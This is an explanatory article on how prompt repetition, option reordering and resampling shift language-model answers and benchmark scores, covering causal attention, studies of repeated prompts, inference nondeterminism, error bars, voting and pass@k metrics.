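# Why repeating, resampling or reordering a prompt changes a language model's answers, and what this shows about robustness

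## How a prompt becomes an answer, and three ways to change it without changing the question

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text in reply to a written input called a prompt. The reply depends on more than the prompt's meaning. A model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly and then get it wrong when the user reorders the options, pastes the whole prompt in twice, or simply sends it again. A model's sensitivity is how much its answers or scores shift under a change that leaves the task's meaning the same. Sensitivity matters because much of what people know about these models comes from scores on fixed sets of questions, and testers often ask each question only once, in one wording and one order.

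### From text to probabilities

Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. For the Claude models, Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at roughly 3.5 English characters. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, its internal state at that position, and passes these states through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates the state at one position with information from the states at others. As a result, the word "bank" has a different state after "river" than after "savings".

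Most chat models restrict this mixing through causal attention, which lets the state at each token draw only on that token and earlier ones. The rule suits their training, in which they learn to predict each token from the ones before it. As a result, later tokens carry more context than earlier ones, as *PARTREP* (Widjaja, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) adds that later tokens can draw on earlier states but cannot update them. If a passage comes after a list of answer options, the model therefore computes the options' states without using the passage.

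The model uses the state at the final position to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. When a prompt asks for a single letter, nearly all of the probability may fall on four tokens, for example 0.55 on A, 0.05 on B, 0.10 on C and 0.30 on D. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. It then adds that token to the text and runs the model again to get the next one, repeating until the reply is complete.

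A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. If token *i* has probability *p<sub>i</sub>* at temperature 1, its probability at temperature *T* is

*p<sub>i</sub>*(*T*) = *p<sub>i</sub>*<sup>1/*T*</sup> / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *p<sub>j</sub>*<sup>1/*T*</sup>

At temperature 1, the model in the example answers D in about three draws out of ten. At 0.5, A's probability rises to about 0.75 and D's falls to about 0.22. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, so the answer should be A every time. However, Anthropic warns that identical inputs can produce different outputs even at temperature 0.

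Many current models no longer let testers change the temperature. Anthropic's migration guide states that Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models reject any temperature other than the default. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and the options that return token probabilities from any request with reasoning switched on. To learn how much such a model's answers vary by chance, a tester has to send the prompt several times and count how often each answer appears.

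### Direct answering, written reasoning and grading

In direct answering, the model gives its answer at once, while in written reasoning it first writes text that works through the problem. Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking* describes this text as restating the request, trying approaches, checking intermediate results and dropping approaches that fail. Reasoning tokens come after the prompt, so each one can use all of it. Ok and Lee give this as a reason to expect reasoning to reduce the effects of order. Reasoning also means sampling more tokens, and two runs that diverge at an early word can end on different answer letters.

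Much of the research on repetition and reordering used direct answering, which the strongest current models no longer offer as a setting. Users can't turn reasoning off in Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Opus 5.5, but they can in the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 at all but the highest effort levels. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always run with some reasoning effort, while GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run with none. Even with reasoning on, a Claude model that adjusts how much it reasons can skip reasoning on a simple request.

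A test also needs a grader, the procedure that decides whether an answer counts as correct. The grader may be a text-matching rule that looks for a letter in the reply, or a judge model, a second language model that compares the reply with the correct answer. It may also compare probabilities. In their main experiments, Ok and Lee checked which of the four option letters had the highest probability as the next token, so the model never had to write anything. The choice of grader can change the score substantially. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, kept one model's replies to a set of school mathematics problems the same and changed only the rule that extracts the final answer from the text. Accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

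### Repetition, reordering and resampling

A chemistry question shows the three changes side by side. It is shortened from one in the appendix of *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025), and the correct answer is air.

| Change | What the model receives | Does the input differ? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Which of these is a mixture and not a compound? A. air B. table salt C. water D. ammonia | – |
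| Prompt repetition | Which of these is a mixture and not a compound? A. air B. table salt C. water D. ammonia Which of these is a mixture and not a compound? A. air B. table salt C. water D. ammonia | Yes |
| Reordering | Which of these is a mixture and not a compound? A. ammonia B. water C. table salt D. air | Yes |
| Resampling | Which of these is a mixture and not a compound? A. air B. table salt C. water D. ammonia (the same text, in a new and separate request) | No |

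Prompt repetition means sending the same prompt two or more times in one input. The second copy adds nothing a human reader would need, but it changes the computation under causal attention. In the plain prompt, "mixture" comes before the options, so the model computes the state at that word without them. In the second copy, the state at "mixture" can draw on all the options in the first copy. Leviathan and colleagues at Google proposed the technique for this reason.

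Reordering changes the order of a prompt's parts but keeps their content. The parts can be answer options, as in the table, or larger blocks, such as a passage, a question about it and the options. A tester who reorders options has to decide whether the letters move with them. In the table the letters stay in place, so the correct letter changes from A to D. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, moved each letter with its option, which would turn the list into D, C, B, A with air still labelled A. Either way, the tester has to compare the chosen content across orders, because a model that picks "air" both times has given the same answer even if the letter differs.

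Resampling means sending the identical prompt again as a separate request, with nothing carried over from the earlier one. Any difference between the replies therefore comes from the random draws used to generate the text or from other variation in the provider's systems. Papers often call this "repetition" too, which can be confused with putting two copies of a prompt inside one input. A model's repeatability is how often it gives the same answer under resampling.

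Resampling also provides a baseline for the other two changes. If a tester tries each of two orders once and gets different answers, the new order may have caused the difference, or the answer might have changed anyway. Ning and Li (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, measured both kinds of variation in a related setting, a question-answering system whose searchable collection of web pages had grown. Answers from before and after the growth disagreed in meaning in 21.1% of comparisons, but two answers from the same state of the system disagreed in 10.9%. That leaves 10.2 points beyond the ordinary variation, about half of what the before-and-after comparison alone would suggest.

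### Average accuracy and individual answers

Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 multiple-choice questions right. When the tester reverses the order of the options and runs the test again, ten answers change from right to wrong and ten others from wrong to right. Accuracy is still 70%, but 20 of the 100 results differ.

*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), a paper on revising prompts, gives the two quantities names. Write *R* for the number of questions that recover and *G* for the number that regress. Then

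net change = *R* − *G*, and churn = *R* + *G*.

In the example, the net change is 0 and the churn is 20. Churn is always at least the size of the net change, so if the score changes by n questions, at least n results changed. An unchanged score is weak evidence that the results stayed the same, because a model that starts with 70 right and 30 wrong could have up to 30 results change in each direction, 60 in all, and still score 70.

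Real tests show the same cancellation. Song and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol 1,700 questions from graduate-level and law examinations, once with the options in their original order and once with them reversed. After the reversal, 56 answers went from right to wrong and 62 from wrong to right, a net gain of six questions, or about a third of a percentage point. On another 52 questions the model switched from one wrong option to another, which does not affect accuracy. In total, it changed its choice on 170 questions, or one in ten. This single comparison does not separate the effect of the order from ordinary variation between runs, but it does show that many answers can change while the score barely moves. The same can happen when the model is changed instead of the prompt. Singh compared compressed language models, versions that take less memory, with their originals across 1,707 pairings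 of a model and a task. The two scores were identical in 145 pairings, but in 128 of those the two versions got different questions right.

Accuracy doesn't show how often a model changes its answers, so researchers measure this directly with the changed-choice rate, the share of questions on which a model picks at least two different answers across several presentations. Hanna and Feng (2026) measured this rate, which they call the "flip rate", in *A, B, C, or Stable?* by rotating the options of 1,140 questions from MMLU, a widely used test covering 57 subjects. GPT-4.1 mini had an accuracy of 81.8% and changed its choice on 20.3% of the questions. When the model first wrote an answer without seeing the options and then matched it to one of them, its changed-choice rate fell by 7.6 percentage points while its accuracy stayed about the same.

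Retention is the share of initially correct answers that stay correct in every later presentation. In the 100-question example, 60 of the 70 initially correct answers stay correct after the reversal, so retention is about 86%. A question that the model gets wrong in one order still counts as lost if the model gets it right in the next. Adding presentations can therefore only lower retention or leave it unchanged, so a retention figure means little without the number of presentations.

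### Three readings of the effects

There are three explanations for these shifts. The first, which underlies Leviathan and colleagues' proposal, is that causal attention makes the model process early parts of a prompt without the later ones, and that a second copy or a better order corrects this. The second is that most of the shift comes from measurement, through either chance differences between runs or faulty grading. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) attributes to faulty grading much of the sensitivity to rewording that earlier studies reported. The third, closest to the conclusions of Song and colleagues, is that many of the model's correct answers are unstable, so a correct answer to one version of a prompt is weak evidence that the model will answer the next version correctly. All three can contribute, in different proportions for different models and tasks.

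These explanations call for different responses from someone who relies on a test score. Suppose a company wants a model to sort insurance claims and finds one that scores 80% on a test of similar cases. If the answers change because the model reads from left to right, 80% may understate what it can do, and the company could gain accuracy by reformatting its prompts. If they change because of chance or grading, the company should distrust small gaps between competing models and pay for more runs and a better grader before concluding that the model is at fault. If small changes to the prompt can easily turn correct answers into wrong ones, 80% may be an accurate average and still mislead. The company will usually process each claim once, in whatever order its software produces, and the model may get a claim wrong in that format that it would have sorted correctly in the test's.

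## The case that repetition repairs a limit of reading left to right

If causal attention causes most of these shifts, including the prompt twice is a simple remedy. Researchers can test this explanation by checking whether a second copy helps most when something early in the prompt depends on something later, and whether filler text of the same length gives no benefit.

### What a second copy adds

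Suppose a prompt has *n* tokens. Adding a second copy doesn't change the states in the first, because the new text comes after them. But token *i* of the second copy is at position *n* + *i*, so its state can depend on all *n* tokens of the first copy and the first *i* tokens of the second.

The difference is easiest to follow in the chemistry example from the previous section if the four options come before the question of which one is a mixture.

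| Part of the prompt | What its state can draw on in a plain prompt | What its state can draw on in the second copy |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | Option A | All four options and the question |
| Option D | All four options | All four options and the question |
| "mixture" | All four options and the question as far as "mixture" | All four options and the whole question |
| Final token | All four options and the question | All four options and the question |

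Repeating the prompt gives the final token, where the model computes its answer, no words it couldn't already draw on. The usual explanation for why repetition could still help is that the final token draws on the states computed at earlier tokens, not on the words themselves. When the options come before the question in a single copy, the model computes the state at "air" before it reads the question, so only the few tokens after both can relate the options to the question. In a second copy, the option tokens can do some of this too, and the final token can draw on the result. If the question comes first, the option tokens can already draw on it, so a second copy has less to add.

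Kukić, Čuljak and colleagues (2026), in *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling*, work out what happens with more copies. They divide the attention among *k* copies into blocks, each pairing a copy with itself or with an earlier one, which makes *k*(*k* + 1)/2 blocks. In *k* of these, a copy draws on itself from left to right as usual. In the other *k*(*k* − 1)/2, a later copy can draw on the whole of an earlier one. The share of blocks without the left-to-right limit is therefore

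(*k* − 1)/(*k* + 1),

or 0 for one copy, 1/3 for two and 1/2 for three.

Tokens in the second copy already have access to the whole prompt. A third copy makes no more of the prompt available, but its tokens can draw on the states the model computed for the second. Kukić and colleagues suggest that extra copies let the model do more processing for each token. They further trained seven models to label every word in a sentence, for example as part of a person's name, and found that accuracy often kept rising beyond two copies.

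### Earlier versions of the idea

Two years before Leviathan and colleagues' paper, Xu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models a question, then the words "Read the question again:" and the question a second time. They tested this on 14 sets of arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems. With no instruction to reason step by step, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 gained an average of 3.81 points on arithmetic, 2.51 on commonsense and 1.85 on symbolic problems. The ChatGPT model of the time improved in 71% of the experiments but did worse in others. On a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, its accuracy fell from 63.78% to 59.45%.

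Xu and colleagues examined attention inside the open model Llama 2 to see how the second reading worked. Tokens in the second copy attended to words in the first copy that come later in the question, as the left-to-right explanation requires. The share of attention on the question while the model wrote its answer also rose, from 0.32 to 0.40, but a simpler explanation fits this rise equally well, which is that the repeated question takes up more of the input.

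Another of their results is harder to explain by causal attention. On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, ChatGPT with step-by-step reasoning scored 78.77% when given the question once. Giving it the question twice, with only the usual "Q:" label, raised the score to 79.38%, or eight more correct answers. Adding "Read the question again:" between the copies raised it to 80.59%, or 24 more than with a single copy. Both versions let the second copy draw on the whole question, so the left-to-right limit cannot explain the 16 extra correct answers that came with the added instruction. *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Language Model Reasoning Lack Replicability*, which included re-reading in replication experiments on seven models, is another reason for caution about gains of this size.

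The most direct evidence for the mechanism comes from text embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that software can find similar texts by comparing lists. A common way to make one is to average a model's states over all the tokens. *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (Springer, Kotha and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the weakness of this method with two sentences, "She loves summer but dislikes the heat" and "She loves summer for the warm evenings". Under causal attention, the first three words have identical states in both sentences, so the averages make the sentences look more alike than they are.

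Springer and colleagues then tested this weakness. They had GPT-4 generate groups of three sentences with the same first half: a query, a sentence whose second half paraphrased the query's, and a sentence whose second half meant something different. They gave Mistral-7B, a small open model, each sentence twice in a row and averaged its states over the first half of the second copy only. In a single copy, these averages would be identical for all three sentences. In the second copy, the query's average was usually closer to the paraphrase's than to the third sentence's. Since the averaged words were the same, the difference had to come from the later text. In a further test, the ordinary method did badly when the sentences began alike and differed at the end, while repetition did well. Both methods did well when the difference came at the beginning, as the explanation predicts.

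The improvement carried over to practical tasks. On a selection of standard embedding tests, repetition raised Mistral-7B's average from 45.88 to 55.07 without any further training. After the model was trained further to produce embeddings, repetition raised the average much less, from 63.98 to 64.68. These later figures used only the final token's state, which can draw on the whole text even in a single copy. Springer and colleagues offer the reply given above as one possible reason repetition still helped, but say they don't fully explain the gain.

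They also removed the causal restriction and trained the model further without it, which raised the score to 64.23, less than repetition did. Kukić and colleagues found the same pattern in word labelling, where repetition beat removal on average in all seven models, by 0.1 to 3.1 points. If the restriction accounted for the whole effect, removing it should work at least as well as repeating the text. The comparison somewhat favours repetition, because these models did all their original training with the restriction in place. Still, repetition may also help in some other way, perhaps through the extra processing.

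*Just read twice* (Arora, Timalsina and colleagues, 2024) examines repetition in recurrent models, which update a fixed-size memory with each token, whereas models with attention keep a state for every token. The order of a prompt can determine how much a recurrent model has to store. If the prompt asks when Galileo moved to Florence before giving his biography, the model needs to retain only one fact, but if the question comes afterwards, it needs to retain everything the question might have been about.

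Arora and colleagues analyze this limit using the problem of deciding whether two lists share an element. A model that reads the lists once must store the first to compare the second with it, so the memory it needs grows with the length of the first. They prove that if the model reads both lists twice, memory proportional to the shorter list can be enough. In tests on 16 language models and six tasks that required finding information in a text, repeating the text and question raised accuracy by 11.0 points on average. Two of the models they tested used ordinary attention, which has no fixed memory to overflow, and these also improved, one of them from 47.8% to 57.8%. The order of processing is therefore a more likely reason for their gain than limited memory, though both models were small, with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

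### Seventy tests on widely used models

Leviathan and colleagues tested plain repetition, with no phrase between the copies, on seven models in February and March 2025: Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. They used seven benchmarks, including two of their own, NameIndex and MiddleMatch. Of the others, ARC Challenge, OpenBookQA and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice benchmarks of science and general knowledge, and GSM8K and MATH contain mathematics problems. They ran each multiple-choice benchmark once with the question first and once with the options first, which made ten conditions for each model and 70 tests in all. They asked the models not to reason in these tests.

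Leviathan and colleagues compared the accuracy of repeated and unrepeated prompts with the McNemar test, which uses only the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. In the previous section's notation, these are *R*, the questions that repetition corrects, and *G*, the questions that it spoils. If repetition had no effect, each of these questions would be equally likely to belong to *R* or *G*. The researchers counted a result as a win or a loss if an imbalance at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance less than one time in ten (*p* < 0.1). With 40 such questions, for example, a split of 26 to 14 would count, but 25 to 15 would not.

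Repetition won 47 of the 70 tests and lost none. The threshold is loose enough that one test in ten would pass by chance, which would give about 3.5 wins and 3.5 losses. If the tests were independent, the probability of no losses by chance would be 0.95<sup>70</sup>, or about 3%. They are not fully independent, because the same questions recur across models and orders, but this cannot plausibly explain the gap between 3.5 wins and 47.

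The pattern of the gains also fits the explanation. Repetition helped more when the options came before the question than when the question came first. Leviathan and colleagues also padded the prompt with periods until it was as long as two copies, and this brought no improvement. That rules out input length and extra tokens without content as causes of the gains. It doesn't show whether repetition helps by giving the model a fuller view of the prompt or by stating the content twice, which is why the embedding experiment is so important to the case.

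The largest gains came from the two tasks that Leviathan and colleagues designed to show the effect. In NameIndex, the model gets a list of 50 names and has to give the 25th. Repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy on this task from 21.33% to 97.33%. In MiddleMatch, the model gets a list of 40 entries, with many repeats, and has to identify the one directly between two others. Both tasks put a long list before the question, so without repetition the model processes every name before reaching the question that specifies which position or neighbours matter. The tasks show that this limit exists, but they are a poor guide to how much it matters in ordinary use. The result holds up without them, since they account for only 14 of the 70 tests. At least 33 of the wins came from the other 56 tests, which used standard benchmarks and where chance would give about three wins.

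Three copies of the prompt worked about as well as two on most tasks, but often did substantially better on NameIndex and MiddleMatch. Two copies already let each token draw on the whole prompt, so the gain from a third suggests that the extra processing also helps, at least when the model has to keep track of positions in a list.

When Leviathan and colleagues asked the models to think step by step, most of the benefit of repetition disappeared. They had expected this, because written reasoning often begins by restating the request, which acts much like a second copy. Repetition significantly improved results in 5 of 28 tests, worsened them in 1 and made no significant difference in 22. Chance would give about 1.4 improvements and 1.4 declines, so a small benefit may remain. *Replay Before You Reply* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Qwen2.5-32B, which gained an average of 3.09 points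 when answering directly and 0.67 under default prompts. But in Xu and colleagues' tests, text-davinci-003 still gained 2.22 points in arithmetic from a second copy when it reasoned step by step.

Leviathan and colleagues report accuracy and significance but not *R* and *G*, so the case for repetition rests on averages. Even when repetition raises overall accuracy, it may turn some correct answers into wrong ones.

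### Where repetition adds little or does harm

*Asking Again and Again* (Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2024) seems at first to contradict this. The study tested five models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V3, on 500 questions from each of three reading-comprehension datasets. Giving the models each question one, three or five times made no significant difference to accuracy (*p* = 0.70).

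Whether this counts against the left-to-right explanation depends on where the question was placed. In the main setting, the passage appeared once, followed by all copies of the question. The model could therefore use the whole passage when it read even the first copy, and repeating the question did not change how it processed the passage. The explanation thus predicts little or no gain in this setting.

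Two of their other settings test this explanation more directly. In one, the question appeared both before and after the passage, so it was already in context when the model processed the passage. This should have raised accuracy, but accuracy averaged 73.1% over the five models and three datasets, against 73.7% with the question only at the end. Most models already scored above 90% on one dataset, which left little room for improvement, but the other two had more room. For short passages, these models apparently managed well enough with the question at the end.

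In the other setting, the models had no passage and had to answer from memory. The prompt was only the question, so giving it five times repeated the whole prompt. Average accuracy rose from 39.6% to 40.5%. Llama 3.1, one of the smaller models, rose from 24% to 30% on one dataset, but GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V3 barely changed. A short factual question has few early words whose meaning depends on later ones, and repeating it will not supply an answer the model does not know.

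Repeating only the instructions can also leave accuracy unchanged. In *Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive*, Lavrenko (2026) gave seven models 300 medical questions with instructions to work through eight headed steps, such as listing the facts and naming the best alternative. Lavrenko tested each number of copies of the instructions in three placements, which gave 6,300 answers each for one copy and two copies. Including the instructions twice made the models follow them more completely, raising the share of replies that passed all eight checks from 90.22% to 93.17%. Accuracy stayed at 60.21%, with 3,793 correct answers in each case. Individual results did change, with the number of correct answers differing for 341 of the 2,100 pairings of a model and a question. Two copies did better in 170 of these and one copy in 171.

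A full second copy of the prompt can even lower accuracy. Widjaja and colleagues repeated whole prompts for Qwen2.5-3B, a model far smaller than most of those Leviathan and colleagues tested. Its average over seven benchmarks rose from 66.9% to 68.5%, with gains of about three points on ARC Challenge, GSM8K and a set of medical questions, but its accuracy on MMLU fell from 62.5% to 60.3%. They used the complete MMLU test set of about 14,000 questions, so repetition made roughly 300 more answers wrong than it corrected. This drop is very unlikely to be chance, because a gap of about 195 would count as a loss under the McNemar test at *p* < 0.1 even if every answer had switched between right and wrong.

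Results for two other small models on the same benchmark were mixed. Llama 3.2-3B's score rose slightly, from 54.1% to 54.8%, and Gemma 4-E4B's fell from 74.0% to 72.9%. Widjaja and colleagues suggest that the longer input may do harm, since models often make poorer use of long texts. Their results on long prompts only partly support this. On a test of finding and combining information in long texts, repetition raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by 1.5 points at about 4,000 tokens and by 2.3 points at 8,000, but made no difference at 16,000. The questions in MMLU are much shorter than this, so something else probably caused the loss there.

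### What a second copy costs

Before a model writes anything, it processes the whole prompt and stores the results for each token, so it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. Repeating the prompt doubles the memory this takes. The computation for attention grows faster than the prompt's length, because each token draws on all the earlier ones. Doubling a prompt from *L* to 2*L* tokens raises the number of token pairs from about *L*²/2 to about 2*L*², or four times as many.

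Repeating a prompt quadruples the computation for attention, but this is only a small part of the total for short prompts and matters more as prompts get longer. In Widjaja and colleagues' tests, where the average prompt had about 235 tokens, repetition roughly doubled the total computation, from 1.55 to 3.14 trillion operations. Users may not notice the increase, since the hardware processes a prompt's tokens in parallel and the reply stays the same length. Leviathan and colleagues measured no increase in waiting time except with the Claude models on very long requests.

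To reduce the extra computation, Widjaja and colleagues developed PartRep, which repeats only the tokens that were hardest to predict from the text before them. Each token *t<sub>i</sub>* has a score of −log *P*(*t<sub>i</sub>*), where *P*(*t<sub>i</sub>*) is the probability the model gave it based on the earlier tokens, so less predictable tokens score higher. Computing exact scores would require running the whole prompt through the model first, so PartRep uses a small added network to estimate from the model's early layers which tokens would score highest. It then appends the top 15% to the prompt, after a line asking the model to pay attention to them.

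With PartRep, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 68.3%, almost as much as with full repetition, and its MMLU score rose to 63.2% instead of falling. PartRep needed 59.4% of the memory and 79.0% of the computation of full repetition, which is still about a fifth more memory and 60% more computation than a single copy needs. It also requires separate training for each model, so people who can only send prompts to a commercial system cannot use it.

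The benefit of repeating only the surprising words is consistent with the left-to-right account, because the repeated tokens come after the whole prompt. Widjaja and colleagues point out that, by the same logic, the final token is the least useful one to repeat. But a list of surprising words also highlights parts of the prompt, which may help for a different reason. When Widjaja and colleagues instead appended a summary that the model had written, the average rose by 1.0 point to 67.9%, compared with a gain of 1.6 points from a full second copy. For this model, at least, much of the benefit did not depend on processing every word of the prompt again.

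## The case that most of the shift is chance or grading

A record of 47 wins and no losses is too one-sided to be luck, but many reported effects of changing a prompt are differences of a few points between one run in each format. A gap that small can appear even when the format makes no difference, because the model may have sampled different words the second time or the grader may have missed correct answers that came in an unexpected form.

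Researchers can test whether chance or faulty grading explains the changes in answers. If chance does, about as many answers should go from wrong to right as from right to wrong, and resending the identical prompt should change nearly as many answers as altering it does. The gap between average scores should also shrink as researchers add runs. If faulty grading is the cause, the gap should shrink when a better grader marks the same replies.

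### Why an identical prompt gets different answers

Ordinary sampling already produces a lot of variation, and the more a model writes, the more chances two runs have to diverge. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) compared repeated runs of coding agents, in which a model repairs software over many steps by reading files, editing them and running commands. Two runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and went on to try different repairs. On one task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of work in business software, the same model scored 0% in one run and 67.9% in another, although the software started from an identical state each time.

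Rounding is the underlying reason replies can differ even at temperature 0. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0 because rounding removes the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) gives 0.1.

Rounding alone doesn't explain why the order of addition would vary between runs. A common explanation is that a graphics chip works on many pieces of a sum at once and adds them in whatever order they finish. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) argues that this is not the main cause. The lab's engineers multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on such a chip and got exactly the same result each time.

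One explanation for the variation is that providers process requests from several users in a batch. To keep the chip busy, the server's software splits up the sums differently for small batches than for large ones. The last digits of one user's result therefore depend on how many other people sent requests at that moment. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) gives the same explanation, adding that the computation can repeat exactly for a given batch and still depend on which batch a request is in.

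Differences this small matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from two runs of the same prompt at temperature 0. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it wrote a different word and the replies diverged from there. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports the same pattern across several models and chips. Numerical variation hardly affected probabilities close to 0 or 1, but had a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8.

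Thinking Machines Lab's engineers also measured how often this happens. They sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All the replies began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The engineers then replaced the arithmetic routines with versions that add in the same order whatever the size of the batch, and all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, the faster of two versions of the fix increased the time for a workload from 26 seconds on the standard software to 42 seconds.

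Replies can differ in wording and still give the same answer, so differences in wording don't show how much scores move. Yuan and colleagues measured that by running four small models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. On a set of 30 competition problems, the accuracy of one reasoning model had a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 9.15 percentage points, or nearly three problems. On a set of 500 problems, it was 1.04 points. Computing with more digits reduced these figures to 0 and 0.12. The two models that didn't write long reasoning had standard deviations of less than one point on the 500 problems. Rounding can therefore shift scores slightly on most tests, but it can shift them a lot only when the test is short and the model reasons at length.

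### How far a score can move by chance

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions on a test as a random sample from all the questions that the testers could have asked. For a score *s* on *n* questions, each either right or wrong, the standard error is

SE = √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*),

and *s* ± 1.96 × SE gives a 95% confidence interval. A score of 80% on 500 questions has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the interval is roughly 80% ± 3.5 points. The formula assumes that the questions are independent. When several questions share a passage, the true uncertainty is larger, and on one reading benchmark Miller found it was three times what the formula gives.

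This uncertainty has two sources. If *x<sub>i</sub>* is the model's long-run success rate on question *i*, the variance of the score is

[Var(*x*) + mean of *x<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *x<sub>i</sub>*)] / *n*.

The first term of the variance comes from the choice of questions and the second from chance in a particular run. In an example of Miller's, the model's success rates on the questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes the first term 1/12 and the second 1/6. Chance in the run therefore accounts for two-thirds of the variance. Averaging *K* answers to each question divides only the second term by *K*. In this example, four answers per question would halve the total variance, but no number of answers could reduce it by more than two-thirds.

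When a tester compares two forms of a prompt on the same questions, the margin of 3.5 points is the wrong yardstick. If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, the margin for the difference between them would be about 5 points. But a question that is hard in one form is usually hard in the other, so much of the luck in the choice of questions cancels out. Miller therefore recommends a paired comparison, which starts from the difference on each question. With *R* answers that recover and *G* that regress, the standard error of the change in score comes to

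(1/*n*) √(*R* + *G* − (*R* − *G*)²/*n*),

which is close to √(*R* + *G*)/*n* when the net change is small.

The margin of error thus depends mainly on the churn, *R* + *G*. If 40 of 500 answers switch between right and wrong, the 95% margin is about 2.5 points. Song and colleagues reversed the options for GPT-6.1 Sol and found a net gain of about a third of a point, with a margin of about 1.25 points. Their result is compatible with no average effect, or even with a loss of nearly a point.

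Running each question only once also makes a test less precise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that at temperatures between 0.7 and 1, run-to-run luck usually added more uncertainty than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. A paired comparison lowers this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over many answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4. Small effects need long tests even when run-to-run luck is removed. In one of Miller's examples, a test needs about 970 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points.

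Miller advises against lowering the temperature as a way to remove the luck with fewer runs. Suppose again that the success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this time on true-or-false questions. At temperature 0, the model always gets a question right if its rate was above 0.5 and always gets it wrong if the rate was below. A single run has the same variance as before, but all of it now comes from the choice of questions, so extra runs can't reduce it.

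Temperature 0 also exaggerates small effects of the prompt. If a new order lowers the probability of the correct answer from 0.51 to 0.49, the model's expected score on that question drops by 0.02 at temperature 1, but from 1 to 0 at temperature 0. Studies that count only the most probable answer, as Ok and Lee's main experiments did, can therefore record a reversal when the probabilities have barely changed.

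Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't make an agent's score repeatable either. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models on 500 software repairs, each with two sets of tools and at two temperatures, and ran each of these 12 setups ten times. The best and worst runs of the same setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One setup at temperature 0 ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. They conclude that an improvement of 2 or 3 points may be noise if it rests on single runs. Changing the temperature can also change the average score. With the same tools, one model solved an average of 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0.

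### Voting and repeated success

A tester who has several answers to each question can average their scores or score only the most common one, which is called voting. Wang points out that averaging leaves the expected score unchanged, while voting changes it. In 2022, Google researchers introduced voting for written reasoning under the name self-consistency, in which the model reasons through a problem several times and the most common final answer becomes its reply.

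Suppose a model gets a question right with probability *p* on each independent try, and all its wrong answers are the same. The majority of five votes is then correct with probability

Σ<sub>*k*=3..5</sub> C(5, *k*) *p*<sup>*k*</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>5−*k*</sup>,

where C(5, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the five tries.

| Chance that one answer is right | Chance that the majority of five is right |
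|---|---|
| 40% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 68% |
| 80% | 94% |
| 90% | 99% |

Voting makes a model's most likely answer more likely, whether it is right or wrong. If a model has a 60% chance of success on half of a test's two-option questions and a 40% chance on the other half, voting raises the first figure and lowers the second by the same amount, so the average stays at 50%. Voting helps more when the wrong answers are scattered. If the correct option has a probability of 40% and three wrong ones have 20% each, the correct option will almost certainly win a large enough vote.

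Majority voting is a poor way to remove noise before comparing two forms of a prompt, because it can enlarge the difference between them. If one form has a 55% chance of success and the other 60%, a majority vote over five answers raises these to 59% and 68%, so the gap grows from 5 points to 9.

Two other measures keep the individual tries separate. Pass@*k* is the probability of at least one success in *k* tries, and pass^*k* is the probability that all *k* succeed. To estimate them, a tester can run each task *m* times, count the *c* successes, and calculate

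pass@*k* = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*)/C(*m*, *k*) and pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*)/C(*m*, *k*),

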